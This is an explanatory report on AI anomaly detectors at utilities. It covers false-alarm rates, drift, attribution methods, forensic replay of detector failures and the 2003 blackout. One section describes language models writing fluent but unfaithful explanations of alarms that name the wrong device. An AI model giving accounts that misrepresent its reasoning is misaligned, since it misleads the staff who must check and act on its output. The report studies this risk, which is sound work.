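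New equipment can suddenly cause the same problem. In *Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (2026), a detector that monitors packet timing caught 19 of 20 attacks over wired links with no false alarms. Over a poor 5G connection, it caught 15 and raised 17 false alarms, even though the researchers had trained it on that connection. Retraining therefore doesn't always help, because normal and abnormal traffic are harder to tell apart on a noisier network.

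*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much drift can increase false alarms. The researchers converted the saved prediction errors of five detectors to a common score and set a threshold that only 1% of the normal training data exceeded. On SWaT's test data, that threshold flagged between 78% and 80% of normal moments for four of the detectors and 1.3% for the fifth, GeCo. These are not the false-alarm rates of finished products, because the researchers devised the common score themselves and it differs from the alarm rules the detectors normally use. The results do show that a threshold can become useless within a week or so.

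One remedy is to keep updating the detector's baseline of normal behavior. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window of recent data. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random attack moment scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC rose by 0.20 to 0.34 for three detectors on WADI, a water distribution testbed. On SWaT, however, the ten-hour attack filled most of the window and became part of the baseline. The AUC of GeCo, a detector that had not drifted, fell from 0.89 to 0.52, even though the researchers paused updates while alarms were frequent.

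Updating only the detectors that a separate check had marked as stale worked best, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. But the check used the whole recording, including data a utility would not yet have had when deciding whether to update. Adjusting only the threshold also helped sometimes. For one detector on SWaT, it cut the false-positive rate from about 80% to 3.3%, which would still mean 1,900 flagged minutes a day at the hypothetical utility.

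### What a trial on live data can establish

A utility can measure a detector's false alarms by running it in shadow mode, where it processes live data but nobody acts on its output. If the detector raises no false alarms in $n$ hours, the true hourly rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 336 hours, or two weeks, *Detection of dark compute* gives the limit as 0.9% an hour, which is 1.5 false alarms a week. Two weeks without a false alarm therefore aren't enough to confirm a target of one a week. The utility would need three weeks with no false alarms, or nearly five weeks with one.

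The calculation assumes a constant false-alarm rate, which drift makes unlikely, so a three-week trial in October is a poor guide to the rate in January. A year of shadow mode covers each season once, but it measures only false alarms, because the utility will probably have no intrusions during the trial. To measure how well the detector catches attacks, the utility would have to stage them on spare equipment.

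No one seems to have published false-alarm figures from a trial of an AI intrusion detector at a working utility, though utilities and vendors may have private results. The closest public evidence is about water quality. *AquaFusionNet* (2025) describes a system that combines microscope images with sensor readings to warn of contamination. The system ran at seven sites from January to June 2025, and laboratory tests failed to confirm 2.3% of its high-risk alerts. Its developers call this a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alerts that were false, which is much harder to keep low than the share of normal moments wrongly flagged. In the running example, 99.7% of the intrusion detector's alerts are false. The difference comes mostly from the base rate, since contaminated water is far more common than an intruder, and a laboratory can check for contamination.

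### Predicting equipment failure

False alarms are a much smaller problem for detectors that look for failing equipment. Suppose the utility has 80 transformers and scores each one once a day. Two develop a fault during the year, and each fault shows in the readings for 30 days before the transformer fails. With the same 90% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector raises 54 true alarms and about 29 false ones. Roughly two alarms in three are real, compared with one in 390 for intrusions.

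The detector is no better than before, but faults take up 60 of 29,200 transformer-days, a share about 720 times the intrusion's share of minutes. Staff also have days to check an alarm, for instance by testing an oil sample, and a persistent fault will raise another alarm the next day if they miss the first.

Labelled examples are more common too, because utilities keep repair records and can pool them across similar machines, but those records can still mislead. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026), a study of failure prediction at a particle accelerator, used recordings that covered only the moments around each shutdown. The study could count false alarms within those recordings but not during normal running, so it could not calculate a true false-alarm rate, and it recommends shadow mode to obtain one. A utility that saves detailed transformer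 data only after a fault would have the same gap, which it could close at little expense by also storing data from some ordinary weeks.

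## Explaining an alarm to the people who must act on it

The hypothetical utility's intrusion detector raises 58 false alarms a day, and staff have to look into each one. How long that takes depends partly on the information that comes with the alarm. If an explanation cut the work on each alarm from ten minutes to two, it would save almost eight hours of staff time a day. The same improvement to the transformer-failure detector, which raises about 83 alarms a year, would save only 11 hours a year. Explanations would therefore save the most time on intrusion alarms, which are frequent and nearly always false.

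For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect such systems. The interviewees often struggled with the work that follows detection, including finding out what caused an alarm, and had little trust in vendors' technology. The researchers recommend building AI tools for these later tasks.

### What staff need to know

When an alarm goes off at a water company's pumping station, the person on shift needs to know which device is involved, when the trouble started, whether the cause is a fault or an attack, and what to do. The start time matters because the plant may have been acting on false readings ever since. The cause matters because it determines the remedy. A technician can replace a broken level sensor, but that won't help if an intruder is altering the readings on their way to the control room. Security analysts need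 other details, such as which computer or account sent a command.

Several terms for this kind of help are easy to confuse, and a product can offer one without the others.

| Term | What it covers | Example for the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | How far staff can learn why the model gave this output | "The pump reading made up 76% of the score" |
| Interpretability | Whether a person can read the model's whole working directly | "Alarm if the pump is on and the level is not rising" |
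| Transparency | What the vendor discloses about how it built and tested the model | The training period, the sensors used, known weaknesses |
| Usable diagnosis | A likely cause and a next step | "The level reading has been false since 1:50. Check the gauge on the tank" |

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are used in different ways. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, use "explainability" for the calculation that attributes an anomaly to particular inputs and "interpretability" for an expert matching that result to a known fault. However the terms are used, software can describe the symptoms of an anomaly, but a person still has to work out the cause.

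### How attribution methods divide the blame

In a made-up example of how attribution methods work, a station has a tank, a pump that fills it and a flow meter on the inlet pipe. At 2:14 the scaled gaps between the readings and the model's predictions are 0.1 for the tank level, 0.9 for the pump and 0.5 for the flow. The score is the sum of their squares, 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.07, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The pump contributes the most, 0.81.

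The simplest method ranks the signals by their share of the total squared error. It attributes 1% of the alarm to the level, 76% to the pump and 23% to the flow.

A gradient method, or saliency map, measures how quickly the score would change if each reading moved slightly. If the network's expected values stayed fixed, each reading's slope would be twice its error. The three slopes would be 0.2, 1.8 and 1.0, giving shares of 7%, 60% and 33%. In a real network the expected values move with the readings, so the software has to trace the effect through the network's internal numbers, which a vendor may not disclose. Integrated gradients, a variant, starts from a normal example and adds up the slopes on the way to the alarm readings. With fixed expected values, it again gives 1%, 76% and 23%.

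LIME needs no access to the detector's internals. It makes many slightly altered copies of the readings behind an alarm, runs the detector on each and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The coefficients show which readings matter most near the original values. Because the alterations are random, two runs on the same alarm can give different explanations.

A counterfactual method replaces a reading with a normal value and measures how far the detector's score falls. This requires running the detector on new combinations of readings. The table gives invented scores for all eight combinations.

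| Readings left at their 2:14 values (the others set to normal) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Level | 0.10 |
| Pump | 1.20 |
| Flow | 0.60 |
| Level and pump | 0.90 |
| Level and flow | 0.80 |
| Pump and flow | 1.30 |
| All three | 1.07 |

Setting the pump to normal lowers the score from 1.07 to 0.80, so the pump contributes 0.27. The flow contributes 0.17. Setting only one of them to normal would not have prevented the alarm, but setting both to normal lowers the score to 0.10.

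**Shapley values.** Game theorists devised these to share a payoff fairly among players, and the SHAP software applies them to models. The method switches the readings from normal to their alarm values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the score changes when each reading switches:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \left(\text{score after switching } i - \text{score before}\right)$$

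Three readings have six possible orders. The pump reading comes first in two of them and adds 1.20 each time. It adds 0.80 when it follows only the level, 0.70 when it follows only the flow, and 0.27 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.39 for the flow and −0.06 for the level, and the three values add up to 1.07. A plant with 51 readings has more than two quadrillion combinations, so the software tries only a sample of them.

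| Method | Level | Pump | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, with fixed expectations | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Shapley value | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

The scales differ, but every method puts the pump first and the level last.

### How the blame lands on the wrong device

Now suppose the tank is nearly full and an attacker replaces the level reading with a false one that is low and drops by 1 cm a minute. The controller starts the pump, as programmed, and water flows in. The level should then rise by 3 cm a minute, so the false reading is 4 cm below what a well-trained network would predict. If the level normally varies by about 40 cm, that is a scaled error of only 0.1. The pump's error is much larger because the pump is normally off at that hour.

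A technician who trusts the ranking will inspect a pump that is working perfectly while the tank overflows. The attributions correctly explain the score, since the pump reading contributed most to it, but staff need to know what went wrong in the plant. Two of the methods even assign the level reading a negative value, because the false low reading made the running pump look more normal and so lowered the score.

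Sipple and Youssef recorded a similar shift in a real building, with no attacker involved. Their detector monitored a unit that heats and ventilates office space. At 11:40 the temperature of the hot water supply dropped, and the unit's valve opened wider to compensate. By 11:54 the detector attributed 74% of the anomaly to the valve, which was fully open when the network had predicted 50%. Half an hour later the unit had also increased its airflow, and the detector attributed 43% to the valve and 41% to the airflow. Both changes were responses to the fault. Sipple and Youssef conclude that staff should look at the earliest abnormal readings and that a system with too few independent measurements will produce ambiguous diagnoses.

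They also compared attributions with 53 actual repairs and counted 51 as successes. The test was lenient, because an attribution passed if it named at least one reading associated with the fault. In both cases where the attribution failed, technicians made the repair well after the fault began, which fits the pattern in the water supply example.

Another problem is that LIME and Shapley values usually explain a model's prediction, while an alarm depends on the gap between the prediction and the reading (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021, *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*). If a simple model predicts a transformer's oil temperature as 0.75 times its load, a load of 1.2 gives a prediction of 0.9. LIME would report a slope of 0.75 for the load whether the measured temperature was 0.9, which is normal, or −1.8, which set off the alarm in the earlier example.

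Their alternative looks for a change in the inputs that would make the prediction match the reading. Here the load would have to be −2.4 instead of 1.2, though the full method also penalises large corrections, so it would report a smaller one. This is more useful to staff, who learn that a nearly idle transformer would explain the cold oil and can check the load against another meter. They still can't tell from it whether the load reading or the temperature reading is false. Applying an attribution method to the score itself, as in the tank example, also avoids the original problem.

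### How often the top-ranked device is the right one

Early results looked promising but came from a small number of attacks. One research team found the tampered device among the few highest-ranked readings in eight of ten attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, but did not evaluate the other 22 attacks. Another study used only two attacks. In their 2024 paper, Fung and colleagues tested the idea on 156 manipulations of single devices, 67 from SWaT and the related WADI testbed and 89 that they produced by altering a simulation of a chemical plant. They trained five kinds of detector and ranked the readings by error at the moment each detector first raised an alarm.

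| Detector | Tampered device ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR (predicts each reading from its own recent past) | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD (measures drift from the training signal) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU neural network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM neural network | 24% | 55% | 66% |

These figures include only the attacks that each detector caught. Even so, the top-ranked device was the wrong one at least 61% of the time. For the three neural networks, the tampered device was on average 14% to 19% of the way down the list, or about seventh to tenth among 51 readings. More elaborate methods, namely saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security data), did worse at that moment, placing it 19% to 26% of the way down.

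Much of the trouble was timing. The neural networks use the last 50 time steps, so an early alarm is based mostly on normal data, and a late one on readings that have already reacted to the attack. In one SWaT attack, a falsified chemical reading shut down part of the treatment process. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted too. Of the convolutional network's 103 detections, 52 came within the first 50 steps, 41 came after 100 or more, and only ten came in the favourable period between.

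When the researchers started the 50-step window exactly when the attack began, LEMNA's average position improved from 25% of the way down the list to 11% for the convolutional network, and from 24% to 8% for the GRU network. But control room staff don't know when an attack began, which is one of the things they want to learn from the explanation.

Staff can get around this after the event by using historian data to try several start times. LEMNA located the tampered device about as well in attacks the detector missed as in those it caught, so an investigator could use it without an alarm. These methods look better suited to investigating an event afterward than to deciding what to do during an alarm. For live use, the best option was a weighted combination of raw errors, saliency maps and LEMNA, calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

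The type of device also mattered. Ranking by error worked better for sensors. When the device responsible had a continuous setting, as a control valve does, saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA ranked it in the top 6% on average. When it could only be on or off, the same three methods ranked it at least a quarter of the way down the list. This is a problem for electric utilities because circuit breakers are either open or closed, and they are the devices an attacker on the grid would most want to operate.

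#### Later methods

Avdalović and colleagues developed a newer method that adds terms for pairs of readings, so it can attribute an alarm to a sensor and a pump together. In SWaT attacks on several devices at once, it ranked a tampered device first 25% of the time, compared with 10% for SHAP, but their detector caught only eight such attacks. Across all SWaT attacks, the new method, SHAP and LEMNA were each right 6% to 7% of the time, and LIME never was. On WADI attacks that involved one device, SHAP was right 71% of the time and the new method at most 56%.

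Avdalović and colleagues also removed false alarms before testing because they were studying how to locate attacks. A utility can't remove them in advance. An attribution method divides up the score whatever caused it, so staff get a ranked list of suspects even when nothing is wrong. When only one alarm in 390 is real, how well an explanation helps staff dismiss false alarms matters more than how well it locates an attacker, and these tests did not measure the former.

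Shapley calculations create impossible combinations of readings, such as a running pump with no flow. The detection model was not trained on such states, so its anomaly scores for them mean little. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to address this problem. To test the pump, the method finds the three periods in past normal data when all the other readings were most similar, replaces the pump's current readings with its readings from those periods, and measures how far the score falls.

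On SWaT, the method ranked 54% of the correct devices in the top three and 69% in the top ten. The best rival put 39% in the top three, and a standard version of SHAP put 6% there. A correct device received only about a quarter of the total blame on average (counting misses as zero), so staff would have trouble telling it from its neighbours. The team also tried the method on an operating blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and reports that it consistently found the right ones, but gives no accuracy figures. One of the researchers works for the company that supplied the furnace data.

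Results for the same method can differ a lot between studies. In Avdalović's test on SWaT, SHAP ranked the culprit in the top five 21% of the time, while a version of SHAP scored 6% in Mishra's test. The studies used different detectors and counted success differently. A utility should therefore give little weight to a vendor's attribution accuracy from another plant, especially if a different detector produced the alarms.

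### Whether explanations improve decisions

An imperfect list may still save time. For their 2024 paper, Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, two of them in electric power, to rate hypothetical explanations from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten readings averaged 4.29 if it omitted the one responsible in 5% of attacks, 2.86 if it did so in 20%, and 1.57 if it did so in 40%. A list of all 34 readings, which never omits the one responsible, averaged only 2.43. The respondents seem willing to accept a few misses for a shorter list.

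Mishra's method leaves about 31% of culprits outside the top ten on SWaT. Judging by these ratings, the seven respondents would probably have rated it between 1.57 and 2.86, though the comparison is rough because the two studies counted misses differently. Some respondents also complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases," and a list with the wrong device at the top could send them on more.

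Ratings show which explanations people think would help, but a better test is whether the explanations improve their decisions. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated office IT alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation.

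| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, with sliders to test changes | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The style of explanation mattered, although the difference between the two best styles was not statistically significant. Nobody judged alerts without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help at all, and a confidence bar may be worse than no explanation. The alerts were partly synthetic, and a control-room alarm about a physical process is a different kind of problem. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the findings as preliminary.

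Researchers in this field also have difficulty recruiting experienced participants. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested AI help for investigating intrusion alerts with 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Results from beginners may not apply to an engineer with 20 years on the same grid, who may need less help or spot a bad explanation sooner.

Other projects make untested claims about how explanations affect users. University of Bristol researchers combined two detectors with four explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. According to Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, the two detectors together flagged 40 of 41 SWaT attacks. In the university's announcement, the project's supervisor said that explanations give human operators "clear insights and enhanced confidence," but the magazine describes tests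 on recorded data and none with control-room staff. Greater confidence would be harmful if the explanation named the wrong device.

A convincing experiment would give control-room staff the same alarms with and without explanations, include many false alarms, and measure how often and how quickly they chose the right response. None of these studies did that, so it is plausible but unproven that explanations would help utilities.

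### When a language model writes the explanation

A list such as "level 1%, pump 76%, flow 23%" is hard for an operator on a night shift to use, so a utility might have a language model turn it into a paragraph. For the tank, the model might write that the pump started outside its usual schedule, that this suggests a controller fault or an unauthorised command, and that staff should isolate the pump. This explanation is clear and fits the numbers, but it is wrong because the attacker has changed only the level reading.

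Unlike the list, the written version may give a reason that played no part in the alarm if the language model is given only the alarm and the readings, and not the detector's calculation. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful.

Rajhans's experiment gives some evidence that well-written explanations make people less critical. Participants read the written explanations quickly and classified alerts fastest with them, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Several professionals said they hesitated to trust unstructured prose. A utility that relies on written explanations to make up for staff inexperience would be giving them to the people most likely to believe a bad explanation.

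*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured the danger more directly, though with photographs of objects. Its 32 participants judged whether a model's verdict on each image was right. An explanation counted as misleading if a participant found it helpful but reached the wrong conclusion. This happened in 3.1% of cases with a model that scores named concepts and calculates its verdict from those scores, compared with 11.7% and 18.4% for two systems that generate a written account of the image. A likely reason is that the concept scores determine the verdict, so they always match the calculation behind it. Participants could see the object for themselves, which made their task easier than diagnosing a plant. Text that misrepresents the model's reasoning may do more damage when staff can't see the equipment.

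Language models could help here because control-room staff don't need a faithful account of the detector if they get a correct account of the plant. A capable model with access to the historian, the piping diagrams and the maintenance log might infer that the tank should be filling and flag the level sensor as suspect, which none of the attribution methods did. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* also aims to give staff diagnoses they can act on.

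It is reasonable to hope that a language model could explain the detector's alarms to staff, and better models make this more realistic. But staff would then have two AI systems to check, and the second would need testing on real faults at that plant, just as the detector did. A sensible compromise is to require every claim in the explanation to cite a reading and a time, so that staff can look it up in seconds. If the explanation says the pump started at 2:05 while the tank level was falling, a person can check the tank's gauge before isolating anything. The US and Australian agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions is compatible with this use, provided that a person checks the reading and makes the decision.

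### Whether to use a model that staff can read

Some researchers would avoid the need for after-the-fact explanations by choosing a detector that people can understand directly. For the tank, a physics check would do. Suppose its base is 10 square metres, the pump adds 0.5 cubic metres a minute and customers draw 0.2. The level must then rise by

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.2}{10} = 0.03 \text{ metres, or 3 cm, a minute}$$

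but the reported level falls by 1 cm. After ten minutes the reading is 40 cm below where it should be. Staff learn that the level sensor or one of the two flow meters is wrong, or that the tank is leaking. The pump isn't on the list, and somebody can settle the question by looking at the tank.

The check can't distinguish a broken sensor from a falsified one, and an attacker who alters the level and both flows consistently will pass it. Fung and colleagues note that attackers can in principle craft false measurements that get past the electric grid's own consistency calculations. The check also needs a meter on the outlet, which an old station may not have.

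Supporters of readable models argue that they lose little accuracy. GeCo, the detector that learns one equation for each sensor, is evidence for this view. In the earlier comparison, it caught as many SWaT attacks as any rival and raised the fewest false alarms. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a compromise from a project with Carnegie Mellon University. The project's network learns relationships only along connections that exist in the plant, so a suspicious link corresponds to a real pipe or control signal. The project reports detection comparable to the best existing models with fewer parameters.

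A readable model does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. The simple AR detector in Fung's comparison predicts each reading from a weighted sum of that reading's last ten values. It ranked the tampered device first in only 8% of the attacks it detected, the worst result of the five detectors. Because it treats every reading separately, it can't tell a device that caused a disturbance from one that reacted to it, so a person who had read the whole model could still go to the wrong pump. A model of how the devices affect each other helps with diagnosis, and a physics equation describes those effects in a form people can read.

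Others accept opaque models because they expect them to detect more. Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that machine learning "will inevitably replace existing model-based methods" because it is better at finding anomalous patterns. He also called the lack of explanations a major barrier to its use, and favours adding them to opaque detectors. A stronger version of the argument is that staff don't need explanations if the detector has a good enough record. On this view, they need not know why it flagged a transformer if two alarms in three are real and an oil test will confirm the fault.

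A record of accurate alarms can justify acting on them without an explanation when the problem is a slow equipment failure. This justification is much weaker for intrusions, because a utility has almost no real attacks on which to build such a record. Accuracy also doesn't tell staff what to do when an alarm concerns a live process. If an intrusion alarm gives no reason, staff must choose between ignoring it and investigating the whole station.

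The choice therefore depends partly on how easily staff can check an alarm by other means. Where an operator lacks the meters or engineers for physics checks, an imperfect ranked list may be the best help available. Any operator can test the explanations before paying for them. Fung, Zeng and Bauer recommend interactive pilot projects to show practitioners how a model works. During a pilot, staff could replay a few dozen past faults with known causes and count how often the right device appears in the top ten. Replaying some ordinary maintenance work that sets off alarms would also show whether the explanations would have let staff close those alarms sooner.

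## Finding out why a detector failed

Explanations of alarms help staff find out what went wrong in the plant, but sometimes the detector itself fails. It may miss an intrusion, or raise a false alarm that leads staff to shut down a healthy transformer. The utility then has to find out why the model gave the wrong output before it can decide whether to repair the detector, replace it or leave it alone.

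*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA and Australian and other agencies, warns that when people can't follow how a model reaches its output, they have trouble diagnosing and correcting its errors, and recovery takes longer. The guidance gives no figures for how often this happens. No utility seems to have published an investigation of a failed learned detector, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and other kinds of software.

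### Saving the evidence

The first step is to copy everything that produced the score, because some of it may change within hours:

- the readings as the detector received them, since the historian may keep only averages
- the preprocessing settings, such as each sensor's average and spread
- the model's weights and version number
- the threshold, and any rule for grouping alarms
- the versions of the software and hardware that ran the model
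- the log of scores and alarms, and of what staff did about them

It is easy to forget to save the preprocessing settings along with the network's weights. In the cold-oil example, a rescaled temperature of −1.8 could stand for 27°C if the average was 45°C and the spread 10°C. If a later update changes those settings to 35°C and 12°C, the same 27°C becomes −0.67. An investigator who saved the old weights but not the old settings would give the network −0.67 instead of −1.8.

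Some of the evidence is lost quickly. A detector with an hourly moving baseline, like those Shi and colleagues tested, will have changed by the time anyone investigates, and the version that failed will be gone unless the detector saved it.

Storing old versions of a detector is rarely difficult. The small autoencoder that Moore tested has about 20,000 connections between its layers, so a copy takes roughly 80 kilobytes, and ten years of monthly updates would fit in 10 megabytes. It is harder to persuade a vendor to hand over weights it regards as a trade secret, or at least to keep the old ones.

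Standard digital forensics covers things like who handled a piece of evidence and when. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it does not describe in detail the evidence that AI adds, including weights, training data and a deployed system that keeps changing. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep a change log for every model version, covering its training data and methods, and that investigators of serious incidents have access to the model version involved, in the same computing environment. They wrote about AI agents, but both recommendations suit a detector equally well.

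Confidentiality can make it harder to find out why a detector failed. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A utility that uses a hosted language model to interpret alarms might choose that arrangement to protect its control data. The vendor would then have no record of the model's output.

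### Replaying the failure

Next, investigators run the saved readings through the saved model. If the result matches the logged score, they have probably saved everything that affected the score. A very different score means something is missing, perhaps the preprocessing settings, and they have to find it before testing any explanation.

Small differences are harder to interpret. A reconstruction detector gives the same score for the same readings only while its hardware and software stay the same. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

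Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, measured this on a small computer of the kind that might sit in a substation. They ran an image classifier and changed only the software component that does its arithmetic. The raw outputs differed on all 1,000 test images, but the predicted labels never changed. On average, about 15 of the 23 binary digits agreed, a difference of about 0.003%. In the worst case only three agreed, which allows a difference of about 12%.

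For a detector with a threshold of 0.5, a difference of 0.003% would almost never matter, but one of 12% could turn a score of 0.47 into 0.52 and raise an alarm. The researchers tested images, not plant readings, so the size of the effect on a detector is uncertain. When they converted the model's numbers to 8-bit integers, every output was identical. In another test, the software accepted their request for one arithmetic component but silently used a different one, so a utility should log the component that actually ran.

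Hosted language models are much less repeatable. Even with the deliberate randomness switched off, the same question can get different answers. The server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. After the developers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. A utility can ask its vendor for this change. Without it, investigators who repeat a request may never see the bad advice again.

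### Testing one cause at a time

Once the replay works, investigators can change one thing at a time and see whether the detector then gives the right output.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | A second gauge or a technician's measurement disagrees with the reading | Utility |
| Drift | Ordinary minutes now score much higher or lower than they did in training | Utility has the new scores, vendor often has the old ones |
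| Gap in the training data | The training data contains nothing similar, and retraining with similar examples corrects the output | Whoever trained the model, usually the vendor |
| Wrong threshold | The score stood out from ordinary minutes but was on the wrong side of the limit | Utility |
| Vendor update | The previous version gets the same readings right | Vendor, unless the utility kept the old version |
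| Integration fault | The readings that reached the detector differ from those the sensor sent, or never arrived | Both |
| Deliberate tampering | Data, weights or settings differ from protected copies, and access logs show an unexplained change | Both |
| Human mishandling | The detector gave the right output, but somebody muted, misread or dismissed it | Utility |

It makes sense to start with the easy checks, such as whether the detector was running and whether anybody saw an alarm. The tests that need training data are the most difficult. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists where such data may come from, including historian exports, engineering workstations, alarm logs, staff annotations and automatic preprocessing. Bad records could enter at any of these points, by accident or on purpose.

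There is reason to doubt a vendor who argues that good test results make a gap in the training data unlikely. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, allowing each a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the classical statistical methods caught every instance of six of the seven kinds of disturbance. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst.

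Changing one thing at a time can separate some causes. Two of the drifted detectors that Shi and colleagues tested on SWaT produced a flood of false alarms. A moving threshold largely repaired the first and worked better than updating the baseline, so the threshold was the main problem. With a moving threshold, the second still flagged 10.4% of normal moments and caught only 16% of attack moments. Updating its baseline instead changed those figures to 1.3% and 35%, so a stale baseline was also a cause. The researchers had labelled attacks and complete recordings, which a utility would lack, and even then they say their method does not assign a unique cause to each missed alarm.

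Tests can also find more than one change that would have prevented a needless shutdown. On the freezing morning described earlier, healthy transformers scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.5. Either raising the threshold to 0.6 or retraining on winter data would have prevented the alarm. Drift is a better explanation than a threshold set too low, because scores during normal operation were higher at every substation that morning. Raising the threshold would hide the drift without correcting it.

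### A missed intrusion with two possible causes

Suppose an intruder replaces the oil temperature reading at one of the utility's substations with a false low one while the transformer overheats. The detector raises no alarm, and four hours later a technician finds the transformer dangerously hot. The utility soon works out what the intruder did, but not why the detector missed it.

For 18:10, the detector logged a load of 1.2, an oil temperature of −1.8, a voltage of 0.1 and a score of 0.10, and the replay gives the same score. The false reading reached the detector exactly as the intruder sent it, which rules out an integration fault. There was no alarm for staff to mishandle. The weights match the vendor's copy, so nobody altered the model after delivery. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would have flagged 4% of ordinary minutes, or 2,300 a day across the 40 substations, so the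 threshold is not a practical explanation either.

The utility kept the model it used before the vendor's March update, and that version scores the same minute at 2.61, well above the threshold. The update therefore made the difference. But the March model trained on the previous winter's readings, and the historian shows two ways in which it could have learned to accept cold oil under a heavy load:

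- **Cold starts.** As in the earlier example of an update, idle transformers took on load on winter mornings.
- **A faulty probe.** At one substation, a temperature probe read far too low for three weeks before a technician replaced it.

In its release note, the vendor says only that it removed "invalid readings" before training. It then deleted the data, as its contract required, and nobody recorded whether the faulty probe's readings were among those removed. The utility's engineers try to settle the question by training new models on the historian's data.

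| Model | Score for 18:10 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the March update | 2.61 | Yes |
| After the March update | 0.10 | No |
| Retrained with cold starts, without the faulty probe | 0.12 | No |
| Retrained with the faulty probe, without cold starts | 0.09 | No |
| Retrained with neither | 2.40 | Yes |

Either set of readings alone is enough to produce the failure. The small difference between 0.12 and 0.09 doesn't help identify the cause, because training begins from random weights and two runs on the same data can differ by that much.

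The answer would affect what the utility does next. If cold starts were the cause, the data was sound and the network needs more inputs, such as the load over the past few hours. The load history would have exposed this attack, because the transformer had been working hard all day and its oil could not have been cold. If the faulty probe was the cause, the vendor's data cleaning doesn't work, and every model the vendor has trained is suspect, including those of other customers. The utility can add the load history and clean its own data without knowing the cause, but it can't tell the other customers whether they have a problem. A saved list of the deleted rows would have shown which cause it was.

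### How investigators traced two software failures

Conventional software can also fail in ways that take a long time to explain. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where the alarm software in the utility FirstEnergy's control room had stopped working. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarms stalled shortly after 14:14. The main server failed at 14:41, and the backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen.

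The technicians did not check with the control room that alarms were arriving. For more than an hour, nobody there realised that the computers were impaired, and staff used outdated information to dismiss warnings from outside. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a technical report on the event, notes that FirstEnergy had no system for detecting an alarm failure. An AI detector could also fail without anyone noticing. A utility can guard against this by feeding the detector a saved abnormal reading every hour and confirming that it raises an alarm.

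The cause took about eight weeks to find, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, searched about a million lines of code and reproduced the failure only after deliberately slowing the program down. The fault was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two processes. Both could write to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted it and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. They could do so only within a window of milliseconds, and the bug had not appeared in more than three million hours of operation. GE sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

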